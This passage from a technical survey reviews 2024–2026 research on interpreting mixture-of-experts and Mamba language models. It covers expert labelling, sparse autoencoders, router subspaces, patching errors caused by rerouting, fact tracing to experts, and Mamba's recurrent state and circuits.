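Toy models give a reason to expect a real effect. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm if the features rarely occur together. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 artificial features and then rebuild them. The dense version had 20 dimensions, and the MoE versions divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

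The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell toward one as the number of experts grew. A feature can interfere only with others in the same expert. With less overlap, the mixture-of-experts models rebuilt their input less accurately than the dense network in this setting, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

The toy results only loosely support the claim about large models. All three MoE versions ran 20% to 25% of their experts, so this comparison tests the effect of dividing the network more finely, not of running a smaller share of it. In separate experiments that added experts while keeping only one active, the experts also mostly had less superposition than the dense network. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature "monosemantic" if its direction overlaps with no other feature's, even if no single neuron matches it, so their result does not imply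 that one-neuron probes will succeed. In 100 networks with ten experts each and standard random initialization, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no features that were monosemantic by this definition.

Experts can be polysemantic even when each is a single neuron. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) built a small language model with 1,024 single-neuron experts in each of its 8 layers. They inspected the ten words that each expert promoted most and found a single clear theme, such as European capitals or words for time order, in only about 15% of experts. They classed 65% as moderately polysemantic, though they also describe these experts as monosemantic by construction, because each reads one direction and writes one direction.

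### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then treated the whole expert as the unit of analysis. For each expert, they searched 2 million tokens of text for the passages where it added the largest vectors to the residual stream. They gave 20 of these passages to a language model, along with the words the expert promoted, and asked for a one-sentence description. A second model then used the description to distinguish 10 more of the expert's top passages from 10 passages on which other experts in the layer were active. They did this for every expert in 14 layers across three models, and most descriptions reached an F1 above 0.8.

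The labels are often narrow. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX formulas. Another completes role-playing game terms, and one in Qwen3 responds to Iran's administrative geography. Herbst and colleagues therefore describe experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks rather than broad subjects or particular tokens.

To test the labels, they wrote new prompts for 30 OLMoE experts and used direct logit attribution to rank each expert's contribution to the expected word. On prompts that matched the label, the expert usually ranked among the top 8 of 64. That standard is easy to meet, because only 8 experts run, so any selected expert that raises the word's logit at all ranks in the top 8. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, but it would leave out a randomly chosen expert 87.5% of the time. The useful evidence is the contrast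 between the two sets of prompts, which shows that the labels describe at least part of what the experts do.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested the same labelling method on ordinary text, using 15 passages in which the router had chosen the expert and 85 in which it had not, about the proportion in normal use. The labels' average F1 fell to 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, since always answering "yes" gets 0.67 on a balanced set and only 0.26 here. But the OLMoE average is barely above 0.26, and 19% of the OLMoE labels scored zero.

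In one failure that Herbst and colleagues examined, the label was too narrow. It described an expert as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming, because a few of the expert's strongest examples involved words like "defeat" and "prevail". The expert also responded before everyday verbs such as "pull" and "call". Every passage identified using the label was one the expert responded to, but these made up only 10% of the expert's passages.

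Lasy and colleagues argue that such failures are expected because an expert covers several unrelated topics. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features should fall into one group if it had one coherent subject, and into about 16.6 groups if the features were random. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert, for example, responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs.

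A single group is a strict standard, since a subject as broad as medicine could easily span several of the 50. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert, which may have removed related features that experts share. Still, the averages are closer to random than to a single subject. When the researchers used 45 features to write each description and listed the expert's separate topics, F1 rose to 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE.

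Researchers have suggested two reasons why training might produce experts that handle unrelated subjects, such as programming and cooking. The first is that these subjects rarely occur in the same text, so one expert can handle both with little interference. The second is that developers usually train the router to use all experts about equally. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts, which discourages having one expert per subject.

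### Sparse autoencoders on MoE models

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on several MoE models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) released them for every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with up to about 128,000 features per layer. These autoencoders read the residual stream, so a feature alone doesn't show which experts produced it.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained theirs on the output of the MoE layer, which makes it possible to trace features to experts. An active feature's value is a weighted sum of the numbers in y plus a constant b, and y is itself a sum over experts, so

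feature value = b + Σⱼ gⱼ (w · Eⱼ(x))

where w is the vector the autoencoder uses to detect the feature. Each term is one expert's exact contribution.

Zhuo and colleagues did this for three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features per layer. At layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of its positive input on average, although the highest router weight averaged only 23%. They call an expert dominant for a feature if its average share of that input is at least 20%. Between 57% and 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert, and 85% to 93% had one or two. Different experts mostly dominated different features.

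The average expert dominates thousands of features, so an expert can lack a single theme even if each of its features belongs to it alone. Zhuo and colleagues had a language model explain up to 2,000 features from each expert at layer 30. For expert 50, 86.7% of the explanations concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% for features from other experts. For three other experts, whose themes were front-end web code, geometry, and arithmetic and polynomials, between 59% and 79% of the explanations matched the theme. However, Zhuo and colleagues chose these four experts as illustrations, and expert 72 covers both algorithms and physical fitness. Without the same figure for all 128 experts, it is unclear whether experts typically have a single theme.

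These results look more orderly than those of Lasy and colleagues, but Zhuo and colleagues examined what experts output, while Lasy and colleagues examined which features lead the router to choose them. Qwen3 also has two to four times as many experts per layer as the models in *RouterInterp*, so each can specialize more narrowly. Neither study has been repeated on the other's models. These studies also leave out the largest systems. Herbst and colleagues, for instance, did not have enough compute to study models like DeepSeek-V3.

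In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) suggest how experts can specialize in a subject and still be mixed. In six MoE models, they ranked neurons by the size of their contribution on five domains (chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code) and kept the top 6.25% for each. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%.

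Many of the selected neurons mattered for only one kind of text, and 13% to 23% of experts held 66% to 83% of these neurons. The router also sent those experts more text from the matching domain, by 26 percentage points in Qwen3 but only 4 in the older Qwen1.5. An expert can hold many neurons for mathematics and receive extra mathematics, yet still process plenty of other text. Because the study ranks neurons by how much they contribute, it doesn't show that any of them has a single meaning.

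### What the router can read

Another approach starts from the router's input. The router scores experts with a dot product, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores and usually the same experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) confirmed this in five models and argues that explaining specialization is therefore at least as hard as explaining the residual stream. Very different vectors can also get similar scores. In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts when reading a difficult exam question as when reading a passage about the history of Wimbledon, but expert use diverged once the model began generating an answer. Labels based only on text that a model reads may therefore miss what its experts do when it writes.

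Ye and colleagues used the same linearity to split the stream into a part that the router can read and a part that it cannot. Stack the router's vectors rᵢ as the rows of a matrix R, so that the scores are s = Rh, where h is the vector the router receives. If a vector is orthogonal to every row, all its scores are zero, and adding it to h changes nothing. To separate that part, take the singular value decomposition R = UΣVᵀ and keep only the columns of V with nonzero singular values. These columns span the same directions as the rows of R. Then

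router-visible part = VVᵀh

router-blind part = h − VVᵀh

The router-visible and router-blind parts are orthogonal and add up to h, and R times the router-blind part is zero. Suppose two experts have vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and h = (2, 1, 5). Their scores are 2 and 3. The router-visible part is (2, 1, 0) and the router-blind part is (0, 0, 5). Replacing the 5 with any other number leaves both scores the same.

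This holds exactly for the normalized vector that the router receives. Enlarging the router-blind part of the stream before normalization would still increase the divisor and bring the scores closer together. The chosen experts process both parts, so only the router is blind to one of them.

The router-visible part has at most as many dimensions as there are experts. In gpt-oss-20b, that is 32 of 2,880. Ye and colleagues trained probes on each part to predict the expert with the highest score, in the current layer and in the next one. Accuracies across six models were roughly as follows:

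| Part of the stream | Current layer's expert | Next layer's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | 99% | 35% |
| Router-blind | 67% | 65–75% |

The 99% is a check on the method, since the router-visible part determines the current choice. The 67% is only a correlation, because the router-blind part cannot affect that choice. Ye and colleagues interpret the last column as a handoff, in which experts turn information that the current router can't detect into a signal that the next one can. The router-visible part's 35% is far above the 1% to 3% that uniform guessing among 32 to 128 experts would give, although they say this part contains almost no information about the next choice. Some of the router-blind part's advantage may come simply from having many more dimensions to predict from.

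The router-visible part contained much less information about a token's language, identity and position than the router-blind part, especially in the middle layers. This could explain why earlier studies found only weak links between experts and these properties.

### Paths through several layers

If each router reads something different, the sequence of experts chosen for a token could be more specific than any single choice. Ye and colleagues recorded the top-scoring expert for each token in layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, over about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with the same sequence of experts, or path, often had related meanings despite looking nothing alike. One path included "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another included "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat). In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons followed visibly different paths depending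 on whether they marked a type in Python code, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes.

To trace the source of this pattern, they sorted tokens at each layer into 32 clusters, using either the router-visible part, the router-blind part or the whole stream. They then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers. Samples of ten tokens from a router-blind group contained 1.1 distinct tokens on average, as these groups were mostly the same token repeated. The average was 1.4 for the whole stream and 4.3 for router-visible groups, which contained different tokens with a shared function.

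These numbers measure variety of wording, not how monosemantic the groups are. An automated judge rated at least 95% of the groups of each kind as interpretable. The numbers also describe clusters of vectors rather than the experts' actual paths. Ye and colleagues do not report a comparison with a random subspace of the same size. Any subspace with only 32 dimensions might lose some of the detail that distinguishes one token from another, which would also make the tokens in its groups more varied.

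Paths also divide text much more finely than experts do. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, so 10 million tokens leave most paths empty and many of the rest with few tokens. Small groups of tokens are more likely to look coherent, however they are formed. Ye and colleagues did not compare paths with equally small groups of tokens from a single expert.

### What would decide between experts and paths

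Herbst and colleagues found that a short label usually fits the passages where an expert has its strongest effect. Ye and colleagues argue, mainly from earlier studies, that an expert handles unrelated material across all the tokens it receives. Both can be true of the same expert. The expert that closes LaTeX brackets, for example, would fit both descriptions if it also received many unrelated tokens and changed them only slightly. For ordinary text, the results from *RouterInterp* suggest that most experts handle a mix of topics, and that a list of those topics describes them better than one sentence does.

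A fair comparison of experts and paths would use one model, and both research teams have already studied OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. Researchers would draw tokens at random from ordinary text, use half of them to write descriptions of experts and paths, and measure how well each description predicts the other half. They would also divide each expert's tokens into groups as small as those for paths, for example by the most active autoencoder feature. If path descriptions still predicted better, the sequence of experts would carry meaning that no single layer does. If the advantage disappeared, it would have come from the smaller groups.

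Lasy and colleagues mention paths as a possibly more tractable unit but did not test them, and none of these studies has run the full comparison. Researchers can label and check all 288 experts in the nine layers of gpt-oss-20b, but paths would be useful for auditing a model only if a manageable number of them covered most of its text.

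## How expert routing affects causal tests

Patching an activation in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model changes the inputs to routers in later layers, which may then select different experts. The measured effect therefore combines the effect of the patch itself with that of any rerouting it causes.

### A switch that gradients miss

Suppose a layer runs one of two experts, A or B, on each token. Expert A adds 2 to a logit, and expert B subtracts 1 from it. The router scores A 0.05 higher than B, so A runs. If an edit in an earlier layer shifts the difference between the scores by 0.06 in B's favor, B runs instead and the logit falls by 3.

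Attribution patching would predict no change, because the gradient through the selection is zero. A softmax over a single selected expert always gives it a weight of 1, so tiny changes to the scores don't change the logit. The prediction would have been correct for an edit of 0.04.

Some routers apply the softmax before selecting an expert, so the selected expert's weight varies with its score. This barely improves the gradient's estimate of the edit's effect. Expert A's weight would be 0.51 before the edit and expert B's would be 0.50 after it, so the logit would fall by 1.53, while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.03.

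The router's margin, the gap in score between the weakest selected expert and the strongest unselected one, changes smoothly. Gradients can therefore estimate whether an edit will switch experts, and Lasy and colleagues used a similar estimate to find the features that most affect an expert's selection. But predicting how the switch changes the answer requires the output of the newly selected expert, which did not run before the edit.

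### The size of the error in real models

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs 8 of 256 experts per layer, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which runs 8 of 128. They gave both models 158 multiple-choice questions. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced an active expert with an inactive one in each of one to three chosen layers. They recorded the change in the correct answer's logit lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer.

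They tried to predict these changes with attribution patching and with the second-order correction from Zhang and Wang. The most thorough version of the correction divides the path from the original expert's output to the replacement's into five steps and recomputes the routing at each.

On 24 of the questions, they ran 32 combinations of two or three replacements under two conditions. Later routers chose experts freely in one condition, while in the other, later layers kept their original experts, although the experts' weights could still change.

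| Average, in logits | Qwen3.6, free | Qwen3.6, fixed | Gemma 4, free | Gemma 4, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Error of the five-step prediction | 0.0553 | 0.0002 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |

Holding the later experts fixed almost eliminated the error on every question. The average effect was still 91% of its original size in Qwen3.6 and 93% in Gemma 4.

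Rerouting can enlarge some effects and shrink or reverse others, so the 7% to 9% differences in average size understate how much it changes individual effects. For the same replacement, the effects under free and fixed routing differed by 0.058 on average in Qwen3.6 and 0.123 in Gemma 4, which is 54% and 31% of the average effect. These differences are slightly larger than the gradient method's prediction errors under free routing. The method apparently predicts the fixed-routing effect well but misses most of the change caused by rerouting.

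Rerouting was also common. At least one later layer changed its experts in 92% of the combinations in Qwen3.6 and 84% in Gemma 4. On average, 3.2 layers changed in Qwen3.6 and 2.3 in Gemma 4.

Sampling the gradient more often does not help. On eight of the combinations per question, going from five steps to twenty left Qwen3.6's error at 0.0569 and lowered Gemma 4's only from 0.115 to 0.113. Xu and colleagues proved why. If f(t) is the answer's lead at a point t on the path from the original output (t = 0) to the replacement (t = 1), then

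f(1) − f(0) = ∫₀¹ f′(t) dt + sum of the jumps where experts switch

More samples improve the estimate of the integral, but the integral leaves out the jumps. In the two-expert example, the integral is 0 and the only jump is −3.

Integrated gradients, a method that scores input tokens, has the same problem. It adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and the scores should sum to the total change in the logit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this in OLMoE on 60 questions. When the model recomputed its routing along the path, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the total change was 56% of the total change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When the experts were fixed to those chosen for the real input, the gap fell steadily from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Smaller tests on Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE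 showed the same pattern less clearly.

Gradient scores can rank components usefully even when the sizes of the scores are wrong. In Nguyen's tests, removing tokens in the order of their scores beat removing them in random order for 91% of predictions. In Qwen3.6, the five-step method found 63% of the five most influential of 32 combinations, compared with 16% for a random choice.

Attribution graphs for MoE models may have the same problem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that, in preliminary graphs of two Qwen models, pruning removed every routed-expert neuron in layers 25 to 29. The experiment can't show whether those experts mattered little for the 23 short prompts or the graph method handles them badly.

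### Predicting the rerouting

Xu and colleagues built a correction that estimates the missing part. It works in three steps:

1. Run the unedited prompt once. Record every router's scores and the outputs of all candidate experts, including those the router did not select. Compute gradients that link each expert's output to later router scores and to the answer.
2. Use these records as a simplified model of the network. Estimate the effect of the edit in it twice, once with later layers choosing their experts again and once with the original experts fixed.
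3. Add the difference between the two estimates to the second-order prediction.

Compared with the five-step method, this reduced the error across all 158 questions by 60% to 63% in Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% in Gemma 4, depending on the question set. The share of the top five combinations it found rose from 63% to 79% in Qwen3.6. In Gemma 4, that share rose from 78% to 83%, but the increase is about the size of its standard error and may be due to chance.

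The correction also did better than summing the measured effects of the single replacements, which recovered 69% and 77% of the top five. Each measured effect already includes the rerouting that one replacement causes. But two replacements together can push a later router over a threshold that neither reaches alone, so an analyst can't assume that effects add.

For now, the correction helps explain the error but is too slow to be a practical tool. For 32 combinations in Qwen3.6, it took about 112 seconds per question, while running all the edits took 2.3 seconds. Most of the 112 seconds is preparation that could be reused for more edits of the same prompt. Even without that preparation, computing the derivative for each edit takes 19 times as long as running the edit in Qwen3.6, and 5 times as long in Gemma 4.

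### Fixed and natural routing answer different questions

In the two-expert example, the edit has an effect of 0 under fixed routing, where A stays selected, and −3 under natural routing, where the router can select a different expert. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Natural routing shows what the model would do if the activation changed. Fixed routing shows how the change passes through the experts the model used, which is closer to what a circuit diagram of one run depicts. Some attribution graphs similarly hold attention patterns fixed.

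Fixed routing can make experts process a vector that the router would not have sent them. The model would then never produce that combination of vector and experts by itself, so its output may not reflect its normal behavior.

*Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (Gu, 2026) shows why the difference between the two tests doesn't give a single answer for the share due to rerouting. Gu disturbed OLMoE by simulating 4-bit storage of the keys and values that attention reads from earlier tokens, then tested every combination of original or disturbed computation with original or disturbed choice of experts. The table gives the increase in loss over the undisturbed model.

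| | Original experts | Experts from the disturbed run |
|---|---|---|
| Original computation | 0 | 0.0092 |
| Disturbed computation | 0.0582 | 0.0757 |

The share of the damage attributed to routing depends on whether the analyst changes the experts or disturbs the rest of the computation first, because the two effects interact. Changing the experts in the same way adds 0.0092 to the loss when the rest of the computation is intact and 0.0175 when it is disturbed. By the second figure, routing accounts for 23% of the damage in this run. Gu's main estimate is 31%, with a confidence interval of 20% to 41%.

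Researchers also have to decide what happens in the edited layer itself. Suppose a layer runs two of four experts, which score 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. There are at least three ways to remove the first expert:

| Method | Layer output |
|---|---|
| Set its output to zero | 0.27 × second |
| Set it to zero and rescale the remaining weight | 1 × second |
| Block it before selection | 0.73 × second + 0.27 × third |

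Setting an expert's output to zero measures what that expert contributed, while blocking the expert so that another replaces it measures whether the model can manage with a substitute. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, used the first approach in OLMoE and found that removing most of a token's active experts had little effect in most of the layers they tested. Removing seven of the eight in any one of five layers among the first ten raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average. Doing the same in the last layer raised it by 0.431.

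Engmann and colleagues also tested whether routing statistics can replace such experiments. They compared the active experts that ranked highest and lowest on four measures, including how often the router used an expert and how large its activations were. Across five layers in each of three models, none of the measures reliably predicted which expert's removal would do more damage. Each test used 200 tokens and could have missed small effects, but an analyst can't identify important experts just by counting how often they run.

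*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes a narrower test that changes part of one router's input and recomputes only that router's selection of experts. Later layers never receive the change, so the test shows what influences the selection but not whether the selection affects the model's output.

### Tracing facts to experts

Researchers often use patching to find where a model retrieves a fact. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, asked whether patching can trace the retrieval to a single expert. They used incomplete statements such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" as prompts and measured how much higher the logit was for the true answer, "Virginia", than for a false one, "Milan".

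They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject. They then restored the clean output of one MoE layer at the last token and measured how much of the lead returned, which they call the rescue. They chose a layer and an expert using 128 facts per model, and tested the choice on another 128.

Restoring a single expert is harder because the clean and noised runs may use different experts. Lu and colleagues defined an expert's contribution as the change in the layer's output when they suppressed that expert without choosing a substitute or rescaling the other weights. An expert that the router did not select has a contribution of zero. To restore an expert, they added its clean contribution minus its noised contribution to the noised run.

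In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring layer 44 increased the true answer's lead by 0.901. Restoring only expert 69 in that layer increased it by 0.463, or 51% as much. Other active experts there had much smaller effects on average. Expert 69 still had a larger effect than an expert with a similar router weight after the researchers scaled both contributions to the same length, so neither a high router weight nor a large output fully explains its advantage. Its contribution from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.032), so its contribution was specific to each fact.

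This does not mean that expert 69 stores the facts, because it had the largest effect of the active experts in fewer than half of the cases, and restoring it never made the true answer the model's top prediction. Restoring the whole layer had about twice the effect of restoring expert 69 alone, so the rest of the layer also mattered.

The result was different in Mixtral. Restoring layer 19 increased the lead by 0.457, but the selected expert accounted for only 0.099 and did worse than the other active expert. The two experts the router chose in the clean run together outperformed random pairs by 0.303.

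That comparison favors the chosen pair, because restoring an expert used in neither the clean nor the noised run has no effect. In 58 of the 128 cases, both runs used the same two experts, so every alternative pair included at least one expert with no effect. For the other 70 cases, Lu and colleagues also compared the chosen pair only with pairs of experts used in at least one of the two runs. The chosen pair still led by 0.176, which is better evidence that the effect is specific to that pair.

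This pattern is the opposite of what the routing might suggest, since Qwen3 sends each token to eight experts and Mixtral sends each to two. Qwen3's experts are smaller and more numerous, which may allow narrower roles, but the two models also differ in their training data, their tokenizers and which facts passed the filters.

The results depend on fixed routing in layers 44 and 19, so they do not show what would happen if the model lost expert 69 and chose a substitute. Lu and colleagues do not describe fixing the routers in later layers, so the rescue presumably includes the effects of any rerouting there. This matters more for Mixtral, where about a dozen layers follow the patched one, than for Qwen3, where only a few do.

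### Swapping router scores, expert outputs or the whole stream

A patch can replace the router's scores, the combined output of the experts or the residual stream after the layer. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) compared all three in nine MoE models that classified a step in a worked solution as correct or incorrect. In each of 290 pairs of solutions, one had a correct step and the other had an error at that step. The researchers inserted activations from one solution, the donor, while the model processed another.

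Simple probes could tell correct steps from incorrect ones using only the router scores at the last token. They scored 0.80 to 0.88 in the eight models tested, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the router scores in every MoE layer with those from a donor input moved the model's judgment toward the donor's label in all nine models, more than random changes of the same size did.

These two findings suggest but don't establish that routing carries information about correctness into the judgment, since a swap that merely disrupts the model could produce the same shift. Suppose the model's preference for "incorrect" is −1 on a correct step and +1 on an incorrect one, and a disruptive swap sets both to 0. Each judgment moves toward the donor's label by 1, even though the swap carried no information about the donor.

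Du and colleagues therefore added a second test. They kept the judged solution the same and compared a correct donor with an incorrect one, both from another problem. In the example, both donors give 0, so the difference is zero and the disruption cancels out. The table gives the number of models in which the incorrect donor reliably pushed the judgment further toward "incorrect" than the correct one did.

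| What the researchers swapped | Models with a reliable difference |
|---|---|
| Router scores, one layer | 0 of 9 |
| Router scores, all MoE layers | 1 of 9 |
| Output of the experts, one layer | 5 of 9 |
| Residual stream, one layer | 8 of 9 |

For the last two rows, the difference had to appear on both correct and incorrect steps. Even a router swap in one layer changed the selected experts in 35% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model, so the swaps were not too weak to matter. A plausible explanation is that a swap transfers little of the donor's content, because router scores decide which experts run but those experts still process the vector from the solution under judgment.

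The residual stream result is less surprising because the residual stream contains the output of every earlier layer. Comparing router scores with expert outputs is fairer because both concern the same layer's update. Some of the differences may also come from wording that correlates with correctness. In OLMoE, a control based on wording alone reproduced about two thirds of the residual stream difference.

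### What to report when patching an MoE model

An analyst should state separately how the experiment treats routing in the edited layer and in later layers. For the edited layer, the analyst should report whether another expert could replace the removed one and whether the remaining routing weights were rescaled. For later layers, the analyst should report whether the routers could select new experts and, if not, whether the routing weights of the fixed experts could still change.

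Where possible, the analyst should run the edit both ways and report the difference for each prompt, since averages can hide changes in opposite directions. This takes only one more forward pass per edit. Gradient scores can help narrow a long list of candidates, but any effect that supports a conclusion should be measured by running the edit.

Reporting how often later layers changed experts also helps, though this does not measure importance. In Gu's experiments, a router's margin predicted fairly well whether the disturbance would change the router's choice of experts, but not whether that change would raise or lower the loss.

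Researchers should also report the numerical precision they used. Xu and colleagues obtained their main results with 32-bit numbers. In earlier tests with the 16-bit format that developers commonly use, their correction reduced the error by only 6% in Qwen3.6 and 14% in Gemma 4. They leave the effects of rounding for separate study.

Finally, a claim about particular experts needs a comparison with other active experts in the same layer and more than one measure of the outcome. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) blocked groups of 16 experts in Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model from Cohere. Blocking the group most associated with mathematics lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and by 11 on general questions, so these experts did not seem specific to mathematics. But when the researchers measured the probability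 that the model gave to the correct solutions, blocking the group did less than a quarter as much damage outside mathematics as within it. The accuracy tests used only 25 and 80 questions, but reporting just one of the two measures would still have hidden the conflict between them.

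## State-space models

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, is the best-known state-space language model. Its layers add their outputs to a residual stream, as transformer layers do, so many of the usual tools still apply. The main difference is that each layer stores information about distant tokens in a recurrent state. Tools that read only the residual stream miss this information until the layer adds it to the stream.

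### How a Mamba layer remembers

A Mamba layer runs many channels in parallel, each with its own small state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, write the computation for one channel as

hₜ = Āₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ + D xₜ

Here xₜ is the channel's input at token t, and hₜ is its state, a short list of numbers. Āₜ sets how much of each number carries over from the previous token, B̄ₜ sets how much the new input adds to each, and Cₜ, the readout, sets how much of each reaches the output. D is a fixed weight that passes the current input directly to the output.

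Suppose the state is a single number, Ā is 0.9 at every token, and one input adds 1 to the state. Ten tokens later, 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of that input remains. If C is 1 at that token, the state contributes 0.35 to the output. If C is 0, the layer writes nothing to the residual stream about the earlier input, although later tokens can still read what remains of it in the state. The D term may still write something about the current token.

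In earlier state-space models, Ā, B̄ and C were the same for every token. Mamba is "selective", which means that it computes them from the current token's vector. A step size Δₜ, often called the gate, controls both forgetting and writing:

Āₜ = exp(Δₜ A) and B̄ₜ = Δₜ Bₜ

where A is a fixed negative number for each entry of the state. If A is −1, a step size of 0.105 gives the 0.9 in the example. A token with a step size of 3 keeps only 0.05 of the state, so it would cut the remaining 0.35 to less than 0.02 and write its own input strongly. A step size near zero leaves the state almost untouched and writes almost nothing.

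Before this recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token with the few tokens before it. After the recurrence, the layer multiplies the result by a second gate and adds the product to the residual stream. Mamba has no separate feed-forward layers.

### Hidden attention

Mamba has no attention weights to inspect, but researchers can calculate something similar. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, expanded the recurrence into a sum over all earlier tokens. The weight of token j in the output at token t is

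Cₜ · (Āₜ ⊙ … ⊙ Āⱼ₊₁ ⊙ B̄ⱼ)

In the one-number example, with C = 1, this weight is 0.35. Cₜ acts as a query and B̄ⱼ as a key. The factors between them, which have no counterpart in softmax attention, measure how much of token j's contribution remains after the tokens that follow it. Unlike softmax weights, these weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one.

Each channel has its own matrix of weights, and there are so many channels that the matrices are hard to inspect one by one. A small Mamba image model has 384 channels per layer, compared with three attention heads in a similar transformer. Ali and colleagues averaged the matrices over channels and then applied explanation methods designed for transformers. They describe the results as comparable. The weights leave out the convolution and the output gate. They are also exact only for the run that produced them, because changing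 a token also changes its step size. Attribution graphs that hold attention patterns fixed have the same limitation.

### Two circuits in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for the circuit that identifies indirect objects in a 370-million-parameter Mamba with 48 layers. They used a harder version of the task with three names. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, then Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, so the answer is "Lucas". The model answered about 96% of the prompts correctly.

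Patching and removing whole layers worked as in a transformer, and both methods identified layers 0 and 39 as important. Finding where information moves between tokens required a new procedure, because a Mamba layer can move it through either the convolution or the state. The procedure blocked both routes by feeding every layer's convolution with values from a prompt that used a different name. It then restored layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Every set of restored layers included layers 39 and 15, but 82% of the sets left out layer 0, so layer 0 seems to mostly process each token separately.

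The convolution in layer 39 shifts each name forward one position, so "Isaac" enters the state at the following token. At that position, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso subtracted the average vector for one name and added the average for another, which made the model favor the new answer more than 95% of the time. This worked across the first three name positions but much less well between a first and a second mention. An earlier layer must therefore mark which names repeat. They did not work out how it does this, or how the layers after 39 turn that layer's output into the answer.

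Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found the same delay in a smaller, 130-million-parameter Mamba while studying induction. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the convolution in layer 17 would combine "Aunt" and "Sally" at the token after "Sally" and write the pair into the state. At the second "Aunt", the model would then retrieve "Sally". The algorithm is much the same as in a transformer, but a researcher who patched the state's input only at "Sally" could miss the write. Neither team could explain the delay.

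### Recalling and editing facts

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso describe two other early tests of whether interpretability methods developed for transformers work in Mamba. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau located facts in Mamba and edited them with ROME, a method that makes a small change to one weight matrix. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose found that steering vectors, the tuned lens, and probes for knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal also worked in Mamba.

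Sharma and colleagues traced facts by blocking what one token passes to all later tokens. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) instead used hidden attention to block a single link, setting the weight between two chosen tokens to zero. It tested Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2 on 672 statements that all the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and blocked links in nine consecutive layers at a time.

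In every model, blocking information flow from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last token in the late-middle layers sharply lowered the probability of the right answer. GPT-2 depended on the relation ("is owned by") most in the earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on it most in later ones. Blocking only the slowest-forgetting third of Mamba's channels had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest-forgetting third had almost no effect.

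No one has yet explained why blocking the last token's link to itself in Mamba-1's final layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, even where it had started low. The method also leaves the convolution working, so some of a subject's information may bypass the block by entering the state one token late.

### Features shared with transformers

Wang and colleagues also compared the features of the 130-million-parameter Mamba with those of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most closely with that feature's activations over a million tokens.

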